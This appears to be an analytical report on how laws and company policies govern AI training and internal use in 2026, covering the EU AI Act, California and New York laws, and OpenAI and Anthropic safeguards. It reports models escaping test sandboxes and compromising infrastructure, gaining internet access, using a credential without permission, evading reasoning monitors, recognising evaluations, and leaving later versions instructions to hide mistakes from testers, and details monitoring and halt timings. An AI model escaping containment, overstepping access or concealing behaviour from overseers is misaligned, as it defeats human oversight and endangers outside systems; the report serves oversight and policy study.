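A rule that applies only at release can still require work during training. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. For providers, the ban applies only when they place a system on the market or put it into service. The lawmakers stated that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

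But if a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material, its provider needs adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' examples include cleaning the data and training the model to refuse. Developers normally have to do both before release, so a developer that ignored the rule until it applied might have to retrain the model.

### Testing on people outside the laboratory

Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. The usual argument for lighter rules in development, that few people are exposed, fails when a test affects members of the public. For example, an applicant can miss out on a job because of a hiring program that is still being tested.

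For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows such tests before the system meets all the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and certain AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If the provider follows the conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The main conditions are:

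- The provider submits a testing plan to the national authority, which must approve it. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- The provider registers the test. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the details required, beginning with an identification number and the provider's name and contact details.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
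- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The consent must be dated and documented, and participants receive a copy, as Mishcon de Reya notes.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The provider reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it cannot deal with the problem immediately.

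Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people concerned.

These conditions are more like those of a clinical trial than those of a product launch. They limit how long the test lasts, who takes part and how much harm a wrong answer can do, but they don't require the developer to prove that the system is safe.

The 2026 amendments widened this route. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that, outside regulatory sandboxes (testing programmes under an authority's control), providers could previously use it only for the uses in Annex III. The amended *Article 60* of the EU AI Act also covers AI in products such as toys and lifts. The new provisions have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

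A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. A state that does so must require a testing plan and most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, oversight and the time limit, but it does not have to require that decisions be reversible. This omission is understandable, because a vehicle's movements often can't be undone. Still, reversibility is one of the few conditions in Article 60 that protects people who never agreed to take part, such as other road users. In its place, Article 60a has only a general duty to ensure a high level of protection, along with the safety laws that already cover the product.

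### Duties that bind during training

The Act treats the training of the most capable general-purpose models differently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, applies this duty "along the entire model lifecycle".

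Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, so small experimental runs before then are not included. Any further training by the same provider is part of the same lifecycle, even after release.

Several duties therefore apply while the model is still in training:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power well ahead, they will usually know before the run is over.
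- Under the code, the provider assesses risk at points it has defined in advance, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power.
- It continues development only if it judges the risks acceptable.
- It protects the model against theft, including by insiders and by the model itself.
- It tracks and reports serious incidents.

The provider need not submit the detailed report on the model, with its test results and the argument that its risks are acceptable, until it places the model on the market.

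This seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes development, and with Recital 97, under which the duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market. The provisions are consistent if a provider owes the duties only for models it eventually places on the market. On that reading, a company that doesn't assess a model's risks during training breaks the law only if it later releases the model.

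The drawback is that some hazards of training, such as theft of the weights or an agent's escape, don't depend on a later release. Companies that signed the code have promised to manage these risks, but Kwon and Casper point out that the code covers only models already within the Act's scope.

### Whether internal use counts

The AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) regards it as an open question whether the Act covers such deployment anyway.

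The EU AI Act can be read to cover internal AI systems. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether the users are customers or employees. A developer that gives its staff in the EU a coding agent has therefore arguably put that agent into service. The Act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU, for example when a company's researchers there work with the results of an agent running in California.

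General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because Article 2 covers them only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on Recital 97. It says that a model should be treated as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Almost any serious internal use involves such a system, since a model needs tools, permissions and access to data before it can do much work. On this argument, the Act would also cover the model inside the internal coding agent.

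Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of narrow systems but not its internal use of general-purpose models, which are more capable and can pose systemic risks.

The case against coverage starts with Article 2, which mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model helping to build its successor.

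Recital 97 contains another argument against coverage, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. It states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, provided that nobody's rights are affected. This would exempt a model that tidies up internal documents, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next product or one that assesses job applicants.

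Pistillo reconciles the provisions by ordering them in time. Article 2(8) exempts work before any deployment, internal or external. Article 2(1) applies from the first internal use. Article 2(6) then exempts a small group of internal systems that the company built and uses only for science.

Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to separate science from product development. REACH defines scientific research partly by scale, as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research may involve a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, science would include building a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it, or examining a model's internals to learn how it computes its answers. The experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model to cheat is much like the first example. Work on making training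 chips run more efficiently would count as product development.

The analogy helps with extreme cases but not with those in between. Pistillo concedes that some pure science, such as the work at CERN's collider, is enormous, so size is not a clear test. Purpose is not a clear test either, because a general discovery about how models learn may soon be used in a product.

Pistillo's reading is the better of the two for systems, because the words "for own use" are in the article itself. It is less secure for models, because it relies on Recital 97, and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo makes this point about recitals when rejecting a broad reading of a different one. The argument from Recital 97 therefore works only if a court accepts that "placing on the market" is vague enough to need interpreting. The Commission's guidelines support Pistillo's reading,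 since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market, but they don't bind the courts.

The proposed order also assumes that training ends before internal use begins. According to an Anthropic document that Pistillo cites, the company gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use "throughout late-stage training". On Pistillo's reading, the training run would be exempt as development, while staff's use of an earlier version at the same time would be covered. A regulator could apply that distinction only if the company kept clear records of who used which version and for what.

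### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). After amendments, the RAISE Act's text closely follows California's.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Internal use is therefore not deployment in either state, and a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report before its staff start using a new model. California's definition also excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

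The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment to include using a frontier model, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so ordinary internal use would have counted as deployment. The amended law leaves internal use out of the definition and covers it through separate duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Same |
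| Review of risks and safeguards | When deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" | Same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, on the same terms |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
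| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No equivalent |

The first three rows apply only to large frontier developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The summaries are confidential.

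SB 53 also reaches training, though less obviously. It covers any company that has begun to train a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing and storing a model. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum level of security, but developers must follow the framework they publish. California has therefore extended the goal back to training but lets each developer choose the measures.

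The incident rules are narrower than they appear in the table. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An escape from a closed test, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, might not qualify if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

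### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that could let internal use escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with changing systems, and missing information. Their analysis dates from January 2026, before the EU amended its law.

The scope of the American laws is unclear mainly because neither state defines "extensively". A company could let staff use a model for months and claim that the use was not yet extensive. The effect is limited because the word applies only to the review of risks and safeguards. The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. A bigger weakness is that neither law specifies how often developers must assess this risk, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to summarise, unless its own framework commits it to more.

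The second gap concerns timing, because internal models can change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

Both the American laws and the European code require more than a single assessment. Signatories to the code must update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their safety argument. The American laws require a regular schedule, although California lets a company replace the three-month interval with another reasonable one. In every case, the company decides which changes are significant. The FDA's remedy for medical AI, comparing each update with the original version as well as the latest one, would suit internal models too.

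The third gap is the hardest to close. If a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers and journalists, but they have no such sources for a model used only internally. California and New York require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to check the summaries. New York learns from its registration requirement which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally.

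The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. It would prohibit a developer from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would have to know a model existed before they could ask for it. A company that used its model only internally could ignore the law for years without being caught.

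In Europe, the size of this gap depends on the dispute over scope. Kwon and Casper write that regulators will mostly receive only a general description of the company's procedures for internal models, because the detailed report is due when a model reaches the market. But they also accept the argument from Recital 97 that building a model into an internal system places it on the market. If so, the detailed report should be due then. A court ruling or a clear statement from the Commission could therefore settle both the dispute over scope and when the detailed report is due.

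The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would include a developer's internal coding agent, if the Act covers it. The Office can demand information and start investigations on its own initiative, but it must first suspect a problem, so reports from employees remain important. California protects staff who work on catastrophic safety risks when they raise concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for doing so.

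### Reports on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the European code. The format is designed to go beyond the legal minimum.

Under this proposal, a developer would ask three questions. The first is whether an internal system poses more risk than anything the company has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through an unusual kind of training that makes hidden goals harder to rule out. If it does pose more risk, the developer asks whether the system invalidates its existing safety case. If so, the developer sends the regulator a new or updated safety case within 14 days. If not, the developer asks whether three months have passed since its last report and, if they have, sends a routine report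 to catch small changes that have added up.

The safety case would deal separately with models that misbehave on their own and with employees who misuse them. For each, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity. It might argue that a model is too weak to sabotage research, shows no tendency to do so, or has no chance to do it undetected. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from weakness to fail first as models improve. They also warn against relying on controls alone to contain a capable model with harmful goals. They would put the details of insider protections in a confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them as a guide.

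Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7, six weeks later. That whole period could fall between two quarterly reports. Under the proposal's 14-day deadline, a regulator would have received a safety case by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. METR has estimated that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones, which also suggests that quarterly reports will often arrive too late.

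The proposal also has weaknesses. A report due within 14 days may arrive after staff have begun using the model, leaving the regulator no chance to object beforehand. Delaney and colleagues also ask only that internal use add no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This reasonably avoids blaming one company for dangers that already exist, but it loosens the standard whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. The developer also answers all three questions itself. Regulators would get more evidence, including the best arguments against the developer's conclusions, but they would still need the staff and legal power to check that evidence.

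### What the research exemptions protect

These gaps don't justify abolishing the research exemptions. Developers train many small models and throw them away within days. If each one needed a risk assessment and a report, researchers would run fewer experiments, and regulators would receive thousands of documents about models that could do very little. The burden would be heaviest for universities and small companies without compliance departments.

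Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive in order to study deception, and evaluators may need a model that doesn't refuse requests. A law that held these models to the standards for a public chatbot would also prevent some of the safety research that regulators rely on. Kwon and Casper want more oversight of internal use, but they warn that defining exempt research too narrowly could discourage useful experiments.

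Low exposure is a good reason for lighter rules when a few researchers use a small model in a closed environment. It was also a good reason for the FDA to apply lighter rules to first trials in humans. But it does not justify exempting a frontier model that can change the company's code, launch training runs or reach the internet, even if only fifty employees use it. Freedom of science does not justify that exemption either, because the company is using the model for ordinary work.

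Lawmakers could decide which rules apply based on what a model does rather than what its developer calls the work. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the model for important work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than a public version. These questions are relevant, but a regulator can't easily check the answers. Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run the model. That would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

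The two could be combined. A company could be required to tell the regulator about an internal model once it passes a computing limit, and the safeguards the model needs could then depend on the answers to the questions about its work and access. Small experiments would stay exempt without paperwork, and the regulator would no longer have to guess which models to ask about.

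## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: safeguards for release and for training

The laws on frontier AI leave developers to choose most of their own safeguards for training and internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic had written policies before those laws applied, and both changed them in 2026. OpenAI began the year with a policy that reserved most safeguards for release, and by November it had a separate set for training. Early in the year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

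### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's early checks concerned release. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that approved the deployment of models above a certain capability level but did not decide whether to train them. That December it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks. According to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*, OpenAI would rate models after adding safeguards, and could keep working on those rated "high" or below but deploy only those rated "medium" or below.

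The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also treats development and deployment differently. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the Critical threshold when it opens an unprecedented new route. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them.

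A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Some of the specific requirements for High models apply even before release.

| Ability at the High threshold | Security controls during development | Safeguards against misuse before release | Safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
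|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required | Not specified |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not specified | Not specified |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three abilities, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard when it published the framework.

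The split makes sense if the danger at High comes mainly from people misusing the model, since few of them can reach it before release. Security starts earlier because a thief could reach it before then. OpenAI added the extra requirement in cybersecurity because it feared that a model able to work alone for long periods might get around its sandboxing or monitoring, leaving the company unable to track every other risk. A Critical model could do damage, including to OpenAI's own infrastructure, before any customer had used it.

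This reasoning left a gap in the safeguards for testing. Evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a High model in a cybersecurity test may have dangerous abilities and few restraints. Only the security controls clearly applied to such a test, because it is neither a release nor large-scale internal use. OpenAI could choose to bring a version under the framework partway through development, but only if it forecast that the model might pose a severe risk before release.

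### A second framework for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It is the company's published framework under California's law and its public summary for the European code of practice. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

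It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But its coverage of lifecycle phases is narrower. The risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They also apply "in some cases internally", when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That wording does not obviously cover an employee who uses an internal model to plan an attack. California requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, so on its face the passage is narrower than the law it is meant to satisfy.

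### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required any model that reached a given level of dangerous ability to meet two separate standards, a security standard that protected the weights from theft and a deployment standard that limited misuse. With separate standards, a company can protect the weights during training without having to work out how a deployment standard would apply at that stage.

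METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic dropped its version of that commitment in the policy rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and on Risk Reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

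A careful company that stops alone could let a careless one take the lead, which is the argument for the change. But every company in a close race can make that argument, and a close race is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A competitor's speed alone does not allow OpenAI to lower its requirements.

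### The August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The public had no access to the versions involved, and OpenAI had not rated either model Critical. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers.

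The incident undermined the assumption that few outsiders are exposed to a High model before release. It also showed that the gap during testing mattered.

A second warning followed on August 7. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

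In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18), OpenAI connected its changes to both events. It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while its engineers strengthened the research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold. OpenAI's reason was that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. It now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training".

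Some development continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new standards, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to better environments.

Whether that complied with the Preparedness Framework depends on whether a model that might be Critical should be treated as Critical. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it did so with Astra, the Preparedness Framework required it to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. Continuing some of the work then complied only if the new security standards were those safeguards, and no outside body had to agree that they were.

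OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. A threshold written partly to hold back development had delayed the model by a few weeks. That may have been enough time, since the framework calls for safeguards and does not ban Critical models, but such a short delay makes it more important to know what evidence satisfied the company.

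### The September halt

The stronger environments soon failed too. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Some accounts date the incident to September 2, but September 20 fits an 11-day halt that ended on October 1.

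This failure is better evidence about containment than the July incident, because it came a month after OpenAI announced tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. It shows that a company can test a sandbox seriously and still miss a way out, though the August work may still have prevented other failures.

### Three stages of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's new arrangements. The post divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

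OpenAI's main protections are sandboxing, monitoring, the model's own alignment, and controls built into the surrounding system. During training, OpenAI depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems, its alignment and the system-level controls matter more.

The table compares the release requirements in the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's approach to training after July.

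| Release standard | What happened to it in training |
|---|---|
| Goal of preventing severe harm | Carried over |
| Trigger: a planned deployment | Replaced by triggers tied to training, such as continuing an RL run with a highly capable model |
| OpenAI is responsible, and its own advisers and board committee review its decisions | Carried over |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Carried over and extended to all RL training with tools for the most capable models |
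| Limits on what the model can reach | Carried over in a stricter form: no live internet access |
| Refusing, detecting or excluding malicious customers | Stayed behind, because there are no customers |
| Evidence that the model is aligned | Carried over in part: OpenAI collects it throughout training but does not yet rely on it to prevent harm |

As with the chatbot rules compared earlier, refusing customers has no counterpart in training. OpenAI also cannot demonstrate that a model has good values or reliably follows instructions while training is still changing both. Instead, it tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

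Network access is the clearest case of a rule that is stricter in training than after release. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It runs each workload inside a restricted sandbox and a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

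During internal deployment, by contrast, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 notes. The safety review between the two stages is therefore difficult, because reviewers have to judge how a model will behave with live access from training in which it had none. OpenAI could make this easier by adding access in steps, much as operators gradually bring a new reactor up to full power.

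The release standard has carried over more to internal use than to training. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the documentation for two models from November, the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI applied internal controls similar to those for outside customers. The standard is easier to apply to internal use than to training because the model is finished and has users, some of whom could misuse it.

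### Monitoring a training run

Safety during training depends heavily on monitoring, because alignment is uncertain and sandboxes can fail. According to Help Net Security, the August system uses classifiers to examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to get round safeguards.

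OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

By November OpenAI also had what it calls a Control Room, which can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Its engineers built this into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team for an off switch.

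The quick stop is useful only after someone has decided to use it. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take three or four actions in 35 seconds, but 360 in the hour allowed by the two August targets. Those targets are upper limits, and OpenAI may have shortened them since. Still, further gains in speed should come first from detection and from stopping runs automatically.

Monitoring also works better when a model leaves readable evidence, such as writing in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this evidence is weakening. According to thezvi, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Monitors that also look at actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But if more capable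 models are harder to monitor, a standard that relies on monitoring while alignment is uncertain becomes weaker, and developers would have to limit what a model can do during training even further.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, while its most capable models were still halted, OpenAI proposed a broader requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." OpenAI conceded that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

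Buhl and colleagues had raised the idea in 2024, but OpenAI's version is more specific about the work involved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists these recommendations, among others:

- Check the training tasks for scoring faults, and penalise models that exploit them.
- Track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run.
- Keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning.
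- Attack the sandbox with saved versions of the model in training, after analysing whether that is safe.
- Store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

The rule about graders helps developers detect cheating, which often shows in a model's reasoning. If a grader gave a lower score whenever the model wrote about cheating, training could teach the model to cheat without writing about it, and the developer would lose that warning.

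Some evidence supports the concern about records and concealment. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reported that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left later versions of itself instructions for hiding mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports another recommendation, that developers be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or scoring other models' answers. If a company discovers in October that a model was misaligned in August, it needs to know which other models learned from that model's output. Nuclear suppliers have a similar duty to report defective parts already installed in a plant.

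The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (RL), not internal or external deployment. A safety case for RL would therefore have to supplement the existing security requirements, which also protect the weights during pre-training.

### How far this resembles an established safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case much as Buhl and colleagues do, as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each part of that definition raises a different problem for training.

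A training run's context is easier to describe than a released model's, because the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections and can list them all. But training changes the system at every step, which makes the system itself harder to describe. A safety case for a run would therefore need a margin for gains in ability, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The British nuclear regulator handles a similar problem with staged cases, which require a fresh argument at each stage, but a nuclear plant is built to a design, and developers have no equivalent plan of what a model will learn next.

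"Acceptably safe" is the hardest part to apply. The recommended practices are sensible, but they become a safety case only when someone argues that together they reduce the risk to a stated level. That argument has to address how the protections might fail together.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a run contains a million attempts to leave the sandbox and one in 1,000 succeeds, giving 1,000 escapes. If the monitor misses one escape in 20, and its misses are unrelated to the sandbox's weaknesses, 50 go unnoticed, which is already more than a developer should accept. But if the cleverest attempts defeat both layers, the monitor could miss all 1,000. A developer that multiplied the two failure rates would then have underestimated the number of unnoticed escapes by a factor of 20. Because separate tests of each layer are weak evidence of the total risk, a developer making a safety case also has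 to test the layers together.

OpenAI also proposes having several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and judged independently, at least one would spot it about 88% of the time. But colleagues who rely on the same staff for information and want the same product to succeed are unlikely to be that independent.

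The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would cover both. This gives research teams a reason to care about safety before an incident, but also a reason to report fewer incidents, which makes the unalterable records and automatic alerts more important.

The nuclear comparison suggests that the proposal is weakest on independence, because OpenAI's reviewers have a veto but all work for OpenAI. In Britain, an outside regulator can refuse consent for the next stage. The Nimrod review showed what can happen when the people writing a safety case assume from the start that the system is safe.

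### Anthropic's narrower response

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests, but that in August the company did not think it had to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible if the rest of Anthropic's training continued at the usual pace.

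OpenAI had chosen what to pause mainly by model, stopping RL on the latest models it meant to deploy, while Anthropic chose by environment. Anthropic's approach is less disruptive and suits hazards that come from particular tasks, such as practice attacks on computer networks. It works less well if a capable model may misbehave on an ordinary task. Engadget describes an OpenAI model that used a credential without permission while answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. A list of high-risk environments would probably have left that task out.

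Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from a Greek technology site. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic now applies a release standard to training.

### Costs

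OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for inference, or producing a model's output, in the activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Training also uses computing power to adjust the weights, so if monitored output accounted for half the computing in a training run, the whole run would need about 10% more. OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin.

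Delay is probably the greater burden. The two halts lasted 14 and 11 days, though they covered different work. Help Net Security reports that meeting the higher security standards also took substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements slow the release of new models and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

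Some of the paused work was safety research, a familiar drawback of applying strict rules to development. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. This reduced the harm the restrictions did while keeping their goal. It was better than exempting safety research altogether, because a model that researchers have deliberately made deceptive needs containment at least as much as a commercial one.

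OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many incidents the new safeguards prevented in these months, so outsiders cannot compare their benefits with their drawbacks. A 20% surcharge looks modest next to the possible harm from a single escape. The value of a further week's pause is harder to judge without knowing what staff did with the time.

### Who sets the standard

The most common objection to these safeguards is that each company writes its own rules and decides whether it has followed them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, argues that a handful of developers choose their own safeguards with almost no oversight and that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

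Events in 2026 support much of that complaint. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The safety reviews described in November follow the same pattern. Anthropic rewrote its own policy to remove its promise to pause, and a legal duty would have been much harder to remove.

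OpenAI did stop training twice and hold back a finished product, at its own expense. Voluntary rules can also change within weeks, as OpenAI's monitoring rules did in August, while a regulator might need years. But this shows what a company can do just after a serious incident, and is weaker evidence of what it will do after a year without one, with a competitor close behind.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. When it disclosed six incidents in September, it wrote that decisions about AI development need to draw on evidence that people outside the companies can examine for themselves. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that month, similarly wanted the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

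There is less agreement on who should verify. The federal proposal would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and place independent examiners inside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but it offers to help companies agree on good practice and does not seek to impose requirements.

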